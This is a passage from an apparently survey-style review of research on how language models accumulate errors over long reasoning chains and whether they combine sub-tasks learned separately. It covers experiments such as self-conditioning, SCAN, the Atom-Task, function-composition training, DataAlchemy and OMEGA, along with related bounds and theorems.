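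Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions influence each other, but they don't identify the mechanism. Their data are strong evidence against the formula, but don't show which of its assumptions is wrong. If a model were less reliable on every letter of a 200-letter string than on every letter of a 20-letter one, accuracy would fall in the same way even if the errors within each string were independent.

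*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports error rates for individual steps. In its main task, a model has to find moves that turn one arrangement of items into another, writing out the arrangement after each move. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Errors were clearly not independent, but this doesn't show that one error caused the next, because some puzzles are harder than others and steps that follow an error would tend to come from the harder ones.

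They also found that accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. In their fitted model, the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step, reaching 4% by step 20. They inferred these rates from overall accuracy instead of measuring them at each step. Puzzles that need more moves are presumably also harder to plan, which could account for some of the rise.

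### What happens when a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether mistakes cause more mistakes. Their prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

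The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so a long context by itself does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Self-conditioning may occur because a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

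This is good evidence that errors can cause further errors, because the researchers controlled the history. It also shows that the error rate can rise without any earlier mistake, which lowers the chance of an error-free chain.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" turned on, which have been trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect. The thinking models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have ignored their earlier mistakes rather than learned to correct them. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when the mistake is in the chain of thought they are currently writing.

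### Wrong starts and recovery

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes within a single chain, using competition maths problems and two reasoning models. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", so it is closer to a first attempt than to a single operation. They judged this step by having the model answer immediately after it. When that early answer was wrong, accuracy on the final answer was 40% lower on average. Hard problems would produce some of this correlation by making both answers wrong, but the difference remained among problems of similar difficulty.

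Their second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the first step. They gave the model a correct solution as its first step, leaving out the sentences that stated the answer. In another version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. This change lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

An early mistake can therefore do great damage, but these models still reached the right answer about a third of the time, so recovery is possible. Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark of problems with flawed first steps, on which accuracy fell by at most 11.4% across eight models. How often a model recovers seems to depend heavily on the kind of mistake, and a single wrong number in an otherwise correct solution may be especially hard to detect.

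Recovery also makes it hard to infer a model's accuracy per step from its final answers. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 dictionary entries in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the formula, GPT-5 could make an error only about once in 10,000 steps, but it may have made more errors and corrected some of them.

Telling a model to check itself is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous total before each turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, describes the well-known finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they correct it without outside feedback, and can make it worse. It also discusses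 a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is particularly bad at fixing. If that is right, stronger models won't necessarily be better at recovering from their errors.

Outside feedback helps agents recover from errors. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered when they got an explicit error message, though often after a lot of trial and error. They had more trouble when they got no signal that they had missed a step.

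Agents can also do much better than the formula predicts. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on tasks that call web services, first separately and then in chains of 20. Multiplying the separate success rates predicted that 41.4% of the chains would succeed, but 74.4% did, excluding two groups of tasks in which no model could complete many of the chains. Recovery from errors is one possible reason. Another is that the grader checks only the last task and the earlier results that matter for it, so an agent can pass without getting every task right. Failures also cluster, because a model that handles the early tasks in a chain tends to handle the later ones, and this leaves more chains without any failure.

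In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 31% of all runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. These figures can't show how often agents recover, because a run that recovered would probably have succeeded and so been left out of the sample.

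## Is it enough to have learned each sub-task alone?

The models that did best on long chains had practised their sub-tasks in shorter ones. It would be simpler to teach each sub-task once, on its own, and let the model combine them. People can often combine skills they learned separately. For example, someone who knows how to step, step twice and jump can also jump twice without being shown how. Researchers have tested neural networks for this ability since at least 2018, at first with models that wrote no intermediate steps.

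### A word seen only by itself

SCAN, a benchmark for translating English commands into action sequences, tests this in its "jump" split. The training set contains "jump" only as a one-word command, while other verbs also appear with words such as "twice" and "after". The test commands combine "jump" with those words. For example, "jump twice after look" should become LOOK JUMP JUMP. The best model Lake and Baroni tested when they introduced SCAN in 2018 got 1.2% of these commands right. The best later attempt listed in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reached 14.0%.

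Li and colleagues point out that a network can fit the training data perfectly by learning that commands of more than one word never involve jumping. To prevent this, they built a network with two separate representations of each command, one for which actions to produce and one for their order. They added noise to keep either representation from storing more than it needs. This network got 98.8% right, but its design assumes that the choice of actions is separate from their order, which is true of SCAN by construction but not of problems in general.

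Earlier networks had done much better when the isolated phrase was "turn left", with accuracies of up to 92.0%. This is probably because training commands such as "run left", which produces LTURN RUN, had already shown them that action in sequences, whereas JUMP had never appeared next to another action. Larger pretrained models don't necessarily do better on this split. Fu and Liu fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it, and the models scored 78.1% and 69.0%. Reinforcement learning added at most 2.5 points.

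In 2024 the evidence on transformers was still discouraging. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, by Thomm and colleagues, found that a model needed more examples to learn a combination of sub-tasks than to relearn all the sub-tasks from scratch.

### One operation kept out of every chain

The results look better when the model writes out its steps. In the Atom-Task, where a model applies a list of operations to a string, Liang and colleagues built a separate training set for each of the five operations. Each set has 4,000 single-step examples covering all five operations, plus 600 three-step and 400 five-step chains that use only the other four. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on each set and got these accuracies, averaged over three runs:

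| Operation kept out of chains | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.5% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 87.1% |
| Rotate | 96.5% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 80.1% |
| Deduplicate | 97.9% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 76.7% |
| Substitute | 96.8% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 70.7% |
| Duplicate | 93.6% | 84.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% |

The model needed to write out its steps here too. When Reverse was kept out of the training chains, a model trained to write out its steps scored 87.1% on nine-step problems, compared with 5.5% for one trained to give only the final string.

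These scores may include some problems that don't use the held-out operation. If the test problems choose among the five operations at random, about 13% of nine-step problems (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13) and 51% of three-step problems don't use it, so the nine-step scores are more informative. Even if the model solved every problem without the held-out operation, it must also have solved about 85% of the nine-step problems that use Reverse, and 62% of those that use Duplicate. The models therefore did use operations in chains after practising them only alone.

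Duplicate may be the hardest operation to hold out because it is the only one that makes a string longer. Without it, strings never grow in the training chains, so the test chains contain unfamiliar strings as well as an unfamiliar use of the operation.

Training on chains of other operations made a large difference. The model trained only on single steps scored 22.3% at nine steps, far below every figure in the last column. The extra practice in the mixed training sets (7,800 operations instead of 5,000) is unlikely to be the main reason, since about 167 three-step chains had been enough to beat 5,000 single steps. It seems that a model can learn to chain some operations and then apply this skill to an operation it has only learned alone.

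### Practising functions alone or in chains

Yuan and colleagues (2025) found something similar with reinforcement learning in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. A model that already knew two string functions, f and g, learned to compute f(g(x)) after reinforcement learning on composed problems. It could then handle deeper nestings than it had trained on. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task in which the model had learned only the separate skills. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data had none of these effects.

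Kong and colleagues used the same 24 functions to compare training on chains with training on single functions. Their prompts contain an input string and an expression such as f7(f11(x), f3(x)), but never the functions' definitions, so the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, must have already learned what each function does. They fine-tuned it on chains of three functions, then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three. They tested it on four-function chains whose combinations were new to it.

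| Training | Accuracy on unseen four-step chains |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on chains of three | 42.6% |

Practice on single functions helped, but practice on chains helped much more. Fine-tuning had already shown the model chains, so this isn't a pure test of sub-tasks learned alone. A chain of three also gives the model three functions to practise per problem and is closer in length to the test problems, so the 28-point difference can't all be due to learning how functions fit together.

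Another experiment by Kong and colleagues is closer to the Atom-Task. They removed 8 of the 24 functions, and every chain that contained them, from reinforcement learning. The model then did worse on problems that used those functions, at every length from one to four steps. Adding the eight functions back as single-function problems recovered some of the lost accuracy but did little for the longer chains. Adding back chains that contained them recovered much more. The ranking of these results stayed the same when they extended training to 1,000 steps. Adding the single-function examples to supervised fine-tuning instead hardly improved accuracy.

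The results were similar for routing, the choice of which earlier outputs a function receives. Kong and colleagues removed one of their ten routing mechanisms from reinforcement learning, then largely restored performance by adding back chains that used it. Shorter chains worked better, perhaps because they make the mechanism easier to pick out. A model can't really practise routing alone, because routing needs outputs from earlier steps.

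What the model had seen in fine-tuning also mattered. Kong and colleagues left 4 functions out of fine-tuning but included all 24 in reinforcement learning. Final accuracy on unseen three-step chains was 0.36, compared with 0.55 when fine-tuning had covered every function. On familiar three-step chains the difference was small, 0.96 against 0.98. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally.

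Models did best on new chains when fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used entirely different combinations of functions, and worst when fine-tuning had already covered every combination used in reinforcement learning. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning on chains that together include every function, then using reinforcement learning to practise combinations that fine-tuning left out.

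They also looked for recombination in ordinary models by labelling the skills in solutions to 643 maths problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which they treat as the model trained with reinforcement learning, used a wider variety of two- and three-skill sequences than Qwen3-4B. This is weaker evidence than their experiments because the two models differ in more than one way, and longer solutions would also contain more distinct sequences.

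### Learning the parts from the whole

Learning seems to be easier in the other direction, from chains to single functions. When Kong and colleagues used only three-function chains for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 points over fine-tuning alone, even though the model had never practised a function by itself. Fine-tuning on chains of two and three functions also gave better results than fine-tuning on single functions, even on single-function tests.

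But fine-tuning on chains doesn't always let a model separate the operations within a step. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems in which every written step combined two operations. The models could then solve longer problems with an even number of operations, but stayed near chance when the number was odd, because one step would have had to carry out a single operation.

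Reinforcement learning on shorter odd-length problems, with a reward only for the final answer, let the models solve many of the longer ones. These pretrained models could presumably do a single addition from the start. If so, they had to learn to write a step of a size that did not appear in their fine-tuning data, rather than how to add.

### What a chain has to have shown

Kong and colleagues explain the value of chains with a theorem about local witnesses. They treat a written solution as the result of many hidden choices, such as which function to apply and which earlier result to pass to it. Each choice directly constrains only a few others. Let U be one choice, and let v be the values of the choices directly connected to it on the level below. The witness set W_U(v) contains every value u that U takes together with v in at least one training problem. A new problem meets the theorem's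 condition if

u ∈ W_U(v)

for every such local combination in its solution. The model can then put the familiar pieces together without contradiction, even if the problem as a whole is new.

The proof goes through the choices layer by layer. At each choice, the new solution combines a particular value u with particular neighbours v, and by assumption some training problem contained that combination. Since the model of solutions has only these local connections, every connection required for the complete solution appeared in training.

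Meeting the condition can be much easier than showing every chain. Suppose all that matters is which function directly follows which. The 24 functions form 24² = 576 ordered pairs but 24⁴ = 331,776 four-step chains. A training set containing all 576 pairs would meet the condition for every chain of four or more steps.

The theorem applies to a model that has already learned which local combinations are valid. It doesn't show that training will produce such a model, and it gives no error rate for the finished chain. If a function appeared only alone in training, the training data may contain no pair that includes it. The theorem then gives no guarantee, but the model could still succeed, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

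Whether a connection is new also depends on how one describes a step. In the Atom-Task, Reverse takes a string and returns a string, regardless of which operation produced its input. If a step is described that way, a single-step example of Reverse already contains the only connection it needs, as long as the strings in the chain are similar to those in the example. We would then expect the high scores from the theorem. But if a connection is a pair of neighbouring operations, the training data contained none that involved Reverse, and the theorem doesn't cover what the model did. The theorem can't be used to determine which description fits what the model has learned.

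### Switching between operations

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, from September 2026, reports a similar advantage for chains in tasks on data structures, such as arrays, heaps and search trees. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning either on single operations or on sequences of them, for the same number of training steps. In a single-operation problem, for example, the model inserts 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence, it could then delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3].

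Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences and maintained or improved accuracy on single operations. Training on single operations often helped only with single operations. The model trained on single insertions did slightly better than the original model on sequences that repeated the same insertion operation. On sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, it did little or no better than the original, including when the number of switches between the two increased. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

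The largest gap came in building segment trees, where the model has to compute several branches separately and then merge their results. On larger complete trees, the version trained on single operations fell to almost zero accuracy. The version trained on complete trees did substantially better, though it also became much less accurate as the trees grew. All versions of the model were nearly perfect at the single operation, so the advantage most likely came from learning to keep track of the branches and combine them.

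The researchers give a bound that helps explain this. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-operation exercises. For each operation and input, take the expected number of times it comes up in a chain without mistakes, and divide this by its share of the exercises. The largest of these ratios is the coverage factor C, and

P(the chain fails) ≤ C × ε.

For example, suppose half the steps in nine-step chains involve a kind of input that makes up only 5% of the exercises. Such an input comes up 4.5 times per chain, so C = 4.5/0.05 = 90. With an error rate of 0.1% on the exercises, the chain could fail up to 9% of the time. If the exercises contained the same mix of inputs as the chains, C would be 9 and the limit would be 0.9%. If some input comes up in chains but never in the exercises, the exercise error rate puts no limit on the chain's failure rate. Segment trees always have this problem,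 because several operations can be ready at once in a chain but only one is ready in an exercise.

The bound doesn't require errors to be independent, but it does require the model to be as accurate on a given operation and input in a chain as in an exercise. A model that has learned a sub-task alone may not meet this condition. Sinha and colleagues' dictionary experiment gives a reason to doubt that it does, since accuracy was lower after a long history even when every earlier answer was correct.

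The converse is simpler to show. If a wrong first step always ruins the final answer, a model gets whole chains wrong at least as often as it gets first steps wrong. So a model that does well on chains must also do well on the kinds of single operation that chains begin with.

The same researchers found the asymmetry in a small test of tool use, where training on requests that need one function call transferred poorly to requests that need several. The benchmark classes the multi-call requests as parallel calls, so the result is better evidence about handling several calls than about using the output of one call in the next.

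### Making single steps easier to join

If the difficulty is partly that single-step examples don't look like parts of a chain, changing how they look may help. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* by making some examples look like later steps in a chain. They put random letters, marked with a tag, where an earlier chain of thought would be, and trained the model to write the real solution after them. Random letters worked better than more realistic text, which suggests that training mainly needs to teach the model that a solution can follow something else.

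In the test, the model solves one sub-task, the software adds another tag, and the model continues with the next sub-task. Without this format, fine-tuned models usually carried out only one of the two kinds of reasoning they had learned.

The results were mixed. One task combined finding the next letter of the alphabet with a multiplication based on a letter's character code. After training on both skills together, Qwen 2.5-7B scored 3.6% with ordinary examples and 96.3% with the new format. On two other pairs of skills, the format added only about 2 points. When Yin and colleagues trained a separate model on each skill and merged the models, the format lowered accuracy on one pair from 54.8% to 19.2%. Llama 2-7B stayed below 20% on all three pairs.

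A small amount of practice on combined problems often mattered more than the format. Yin and colleagues had the models attempt such problems, then trained them further on their own correct solutions. On the two pairs of skills they report for this stage, the jointly trained Qwen model scored 82.1% and 89.0% with ordinary examples, compared with 86.9% and 88.4% with the new format. But on one of these pairs, Llama 2 scored 69.6% with the new format and zero with ordinary examples. With ordinary examples, it had solved none of those problems before this further training, so it presumably had few or no correct solutions to learn from.

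The method also avoids part of the problem, because the software determines when the first sub-task is over and the researchers assume that the number of skills to combine is known. A model that has to work out whether another step is needed could still stop too early.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the training data. The data-structure models that did poorly had practised only single operations, whereas Liang and colleagues' model could learn to chain from the four operations that weren't held out. The 66.7% to 87.1% result therefore comes from a much easier test than one in which no operation appears in a chain in training.

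But this can't be the whole explanation. When Kong and colleagues removed 8 of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning, the other 16 still appeared in chains, and the model had already seen all 24 in chains during fine-tuning. Yet practising the 8 missing functions on their own did little to improve its performance on longer problems.

The Atom-Task's format probably makes joining steps easier, because every line repeats the current string and the remaining operations. A step in a nine-step chain therefore looks almost the same as a single-step example, apart from the longer list of operations and the text above it. Accuracy on long chains fell when the lines left this information out. Kong and colleagues' prompts instead contain nested expressions, so the model has to find the innermost function, work outwards, and pass the right earlier results to each function. It can't practise any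 of this on a single function.

The operations also differ in how familiar they were beforehand. Qwen3-4B had probably seen reversing in pretraining, and may have seen it in chains there, even though the fine-tuning chains left it out. A name like f7 had no prior meaning, so the model had to learn from the training examples both what the function does and how to use it.

The training methods differ as well. Liang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees a correct version of every step. Kong and colleagues compared single functions with chains mainly in reinforcement learning, where the reward depends only on the final answer. A single-function problem ends once the model has applied the function, so training on such problems never rewards the model for correctly continuing to another step.

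This doesn't mean that supervised fine-tuning is generally better for combining sub-tasks, since Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. In the data-structure study, models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well at the sizes they had trained on but much worse on larger problems, while models trained with reinforcement learning declined less. Repeating the Atom-Task experiment with reinforcement learning, using the same held-out operation and format, would show how much the training method matters. Rewriting Kong and colleagues' problems as lists of steps would show how much of the difficulty comes from the nested expressions.

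## What happens when a needed sub-task is missing from training?

Suppose the training data contain only adding and doubling, and a problem calls for halving 50. The model has never seen halving, even on its own, and halving is outside the span of the two sub-tasks it has seen. It will still write something, because some next token is always the most probable. Predicting what it will write requires an assumption about how models behave.

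### An assumption about what the model does instead

Ton and colleagues assume that the model carries out some other task, one that it could have learned. Let Γᴹ be the set of primitives in the training data. For every state x₀ and every task λ, they assume that there is a task λ̂ in the span of Γᴹ such that

Λᴹ(x₀, λ) = Λ(x₀, λ̂).

The left side is what the model does when asked for λ, and the right side is the correct result of the substitute λ̂. For example, a model asked to halve 50 might double it and write 100. λ̂ can depend on the state, so the model might double some numbers and do something else with others.

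This is an unproved assumption in the paper (Assumption 3.2). Several rules for a task outside the span may fit the training data, but that doesn't mean the model will use a wrong one. Suppose a model has trained on "multiply by 3" and "multiply by 4" and then has to multiply by 7. No sequence of the first two does this, since combining them only multiplies by 9, 12, 16 and so on. But the right rule is easy to guess from the wording.

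Ton and colleagues describe their assumption as much weaker than assuming that a model performs every learned task perfectly. It is still quite strong, because every output has to be the correct result of some familiar task. A model that writes 51 when doubling 25 violates it, since adding and doubling can turn 25 only into multiples of 25. A weaker assumption, that a model never correctly performs a task outside the span, would allow such errors.

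### Where the guarantee lapses

Liang and colleagues make no such assumption. Their Corollary 4 extends their bound, which adds up the risks of the steps, to training data from states other than those that the test chains pass through. Let dᵢ be the largest gap, over all the predictors that training could choose from, between the risk at step i in the test chains and the risk on the training examples for that step. Then, with high probability,

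R_final ≤ (B·k / log 2) × (training losses + sampling terms + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T).

As before, B is the cap on the loss and k is the number of tokens per step. The sampling terms shrink as the number of training examples grows, but the dᵢ do not. If the training examples for each step come from the same distribution as the test states for that step, every dᵢ is zero and the bound reduces to the original one.

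For a missing sub-task, dᵢ can be as large as the loss allows. Two predictors could agree on everything in the training data, yet when the prompt asks for halving, one halves and the other doubles. A large network could probably represent both. The one that doubles has a low risk on the training examples and a loss of B on halving, so dᵢ is close to B. With B = 4.6 and one token per step, this term adds about 31 to the limit on the loss, even though the loss itself can never exceed 4.6.

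The guarantee is then empty, but the model won't necessarily fail. The size of dᵢ depends on the worst predictor that training could have produced, not on the one it did produce. In the Atom-Task, for example, a network could in principle handle every training prompt and fail on every longer list of operations, so the dᵢ could be close to B there too. But the models trained on chains still solved most of the nine-step problems.

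*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* gives a similar bound for whole problems instead of steps. Its extra term is proportional to the total variation distance between the training and test data, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two share no problems. The distance is also 1 when the test only puts familiar operations in a new order, so the bound can't distinguish this case from a missing sub-task. Corollary 4, by contrast, assigns the gap to a particular step.

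### Knowing that a sub-task was absent

Testing whether models fail in practice therefore requires experiments that can establish that a sub-task was absent from training. The surest way is to train a model from scratch on synthetic data. However, a pretrained model might behave differently, because it has been trained on many procedures and could relate a new one to something it has learned.

Researchers can also give a pretrained model operations with meaningless names. This ensures that the model has never seen the name paired with the operation, but it may have seen the operation itself. For example, one operation in the *Mirage* experiments is ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. People have long used ROT13 to hide spoilers online, so pretraining data probably contain many examples. The researchers checked that pretrained models gave random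 answers to their problems before fine-tuning. This shows that the models didn't know what the label meant, but they could still have seen ROT13 in pretraining.

A third option is to leave a sub-task out of only one training stage, as Kong and colleagues did. If the model then succeeds, it may be using what it learned in an earlier stage. If it fails, either the earlier training on the sub-task was not enough, or the later training made the model worse at using it.

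### Two operations on short strings

The *Mirage* experiments mostly use models trained from scratch, in an environment called DataAlchemy. A problem consists of a short string of letters and two operations to apply to it. F1 is ROT13, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Asked to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write NCCY, note that F2 remains, and answer CCYN. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The experiments also include fine-tuned versions of two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

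They tested increasing degrees of novelty. The scores below are the share of problems where both the intermediate step and the answer were right.

| What is new in the test | Example of training → test | Trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1 F1 → F1 F1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The combination | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 → F2 F2 | 0.01% | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One operation | F1 F1 → F1 F2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
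| Both operations | F1 F1 → F2 F2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zero scores on new operations confirm that those operations were missing from training, but they are weak evidence about the quality of the model's reasoning. If every training problem uses F1, the label F2 never appears in training and the prompt doesn't define it, so a person in the same position could only guess what it means.

The score for a new combination is more surprising, since both operations were in the training chains. It also seems to contradict the Atom-Task results, where models handled new combinations well. The limited variety of the training chains might explain the difference. With only two operations, training covered three combinations, and whenever F2 came first, F1 followed. A model could learn "after F2, do F1" and ignore the label for the second step. The format of the chains can't explain the difference, because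 the chains in both tasks include the current string and what remains to be done.

The scores fit this explanation. On F2 F2, the models wrote the intermediate step correctly every time and then almost always gave the wrong answer. The researchers point out that the rare correct answers were coincidences, because both operations give the same result for some strings, such as ANAN, which becomes NANA. There are 26 strings for which this is true among the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which is enough to produce the reported 0.01%.

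Other errors test Ton and colleagues' assumption. After training only on F1 followed by F2, a model had to apply F1 twice to HUSP, which should give HUSP again. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but then applied F2 instead of F1 again and answered HFCU. As the assumption predicts, this answer is the correct result of a different task that the model had learned.

But the assumption doesn't hold when the letters are new. Another model trained only on strings of letters from A to M and was then asked to apply F2 and F1 to NNNQ. Its first step produced AACE. No sequence of the two operations can produce this, because both keep three letters alike and one different. The model then applied F1 correctly to its wrong result. So a model facing something unfamiliar may substitute a task it knows, or it may write something that isn't the correct result of any task.

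Accuracy on the missing operations and combinations recovered quickly once the researchers fine-tuned the model on a small amount of the new data, about 0.015%. That is roughly 70 examples if the percentage is a share of all four-letter strings. Accuracy recovered less for new strings, and it stayed at its lowest level when the added strings differed from the test strings in three places.

The researchers call such fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. That seems too dismissive for operations. The model can't have memorised the answers for hundreds of thousands of strings from so few examples, so it must have learned or reused a rule. This suggests that the model lacked information about what to do more than the ability to do it.

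They also offer a theorem in which the chance of a correct chain falls exponentially with the novelty of the problem, measured by the number of new letters, the number of new operations and whether the combination is new. The theorem assumes that each of these independently multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, and the exponential decline follows directly from that assumption. The experiments can't test this decline, because a new combination alone already brings accuracy close to zero.

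### Would a larger model do better?

The researchers found the same pattern in models of all sizes up to 3 billion parameters and in the two pretrained models, though larger models learned the added examples faster. They cite this consistency in response to the objection that tiny models trained only on letter puzzles may not represent large language models.

This is a fair answer about size, but it doesn't address how narrow the training was. The pretrained models were fine-tuned for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples counting repeats, and all of them were letter puzzles. After training only on two-step problems, both models scored 0% on one-step problems, even though each of their chains begins with a single operation. They had apparently learned to produce chains of a fixed length. In the Atom-Task, the smaller Qwen3-4B trained on far fewer examples but more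 varied chains, and it could extend them to new lengths.

So the *Mirage* results are good evidence that narrow training produces narrow behaviour, even in a model with 14 billion parameters. They are much weaker evidence about what a broadly pretrained model does with an unfamiliar sub-task.

### Relations that no training question used

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied a milder kind of absence. They generated biographies of invented people, linked by 39 relations such as "spouse" and "mentored by". Each question follows a path of two to five relations, such as asking for the best friend of the person who mentored someone's employee. The model learned some facts by training on biographies and received others only in the prompt. The main test questions needed both kinds.

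Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B in several ways, using "separate" questions that need only one of the two sources of facts and "combined" questions that need both. Their tests have three levels. At the first, the path of relations is familiar and only the people are new. At the second, familiar relations appear in a new sequence. At the third, called structural zero-shot, the path includes at least one relation that did not occur in any training question.

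| Training | Familiar path | New path | Unseen relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on separate questions | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Fine-tuning on combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning on both | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning on separate questions, then reinforcement learning on combined ones | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |

Fine-tuning on combined questions gave the best results on familiar relations and the worst on unseen ones. (The paper reports one result as both 18.4% and 7.8%, for what seems to be the same setup.) Reinforcement learning after practice on separate questions more than doubled accuracy on unseen relations, although no question at any stage of training had used them. The advantage remained when the model had 512 attempts at each question, so reinforcement learning did more than raise the probability of answers the model would have found with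 more tries.

Reinforcement learning was also much less effective without that preparation. Over three training runs, accuracy on unseen relations averaged 48.8% for models that started from separate questions and 31.5% for those that started from combined ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create new skills only if the model has already learned their parts. They also argue that reinforcement learning is necessary for this kind of generalisation. But fine-tuning on both types of question reached 43.3%, so the mix of training data may explain much of the benefit.

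It's less clear that the models performed a missing sub-task. Cheng and colleagues made sure the facts needed for each question were available, and the model would have known from pretraining what a word like "advisor" means. The relation was absent only from the training questions. We could also describe the sub-task as looking up whichever relation the question names, which would make an unseen relation a new input to a familiar operation. Either way, the result doesn't contradict Ton and colleagues' assumption, which concerns everything in a model's training data.

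Another of their experiments suggests that the difficulty lies in recalling facts. They trained and tested models on questions that needed only one source of facts. Accuracy on unseen relations was 69.5% when the facts were in the prompt, but 3.7% when the model had to recall them from the biographies. A model can evidently apply a general method for looking things up to a new relation, but it struggles to recall facts it has never practised recalling. Consistent with this, 70% of the errors that remained after reinforcement learning began at a fact that the model had to recall.

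### Problems that call for another method

Mathematics offers a less artificial test, because a problem can look familiar and still need a method that the training problems never required. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built a benchmark around this idea, with 40 problem generators covering six areas of mathematics. Its three types of test follow the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity:

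- **Exploratory** problems are harder versions of the training problems, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on an eight-sided one.
- **Compositional** problems combine two skills that the model practised separately.
- **Transformative** problems resemble the training problems, but the familiar method fails or becomes far too long.

In one transformative example, the training problems involve counting the five-letter words one can form from three c's, two a's and two t's, which can be done by working through the cases. The test problem is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Here it's much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the 3 that would need n copies of one letter.

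Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each type of test. The training improved accuracy on exploratory problems. At a difficulty just above the training range, accuracy rose by 53 percentage points on logic puzzles but only 8 in geometry. On the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even after training on problems up to the next-lower difficulty.

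On compositional problems, the model often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in most cases its score on their combination improved by 6 points or less. This resembles the finding that practising functions alone does little for chains of them, but some of these problems may also require a sub-task that was missing from training. In one, the model has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 after training on common divisors of whole numbers and on finding real roots of polynomials. The answer, x² + 1, has no real roots, so the model couldn't find it by looking for real roots that the two polynomials share. It needs some other way to factor or divide polynomials, which the training problems didn't necessarily teach.

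On transformative problems, accuracy after reinforcement learning was often 0%. In one family it rose by 10 points, but the model still used the familiar method and succeeded on variants simple enough for that method. In another family, finding the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%.

That drop shows why it's risky to blame these failures on a missing sub-task. The model could solve most of the matrix problems before the extra training, so it can't have lacked what they required. Reinforcement learning rewarded a method that worked on the training problems, and the model presumably began to use it where it didn't work. The word-counting problem is similar, since any pretrained model has seen how to raise 3 to a power and subtract 3. A model that fails there most likely didn't think of the plan.

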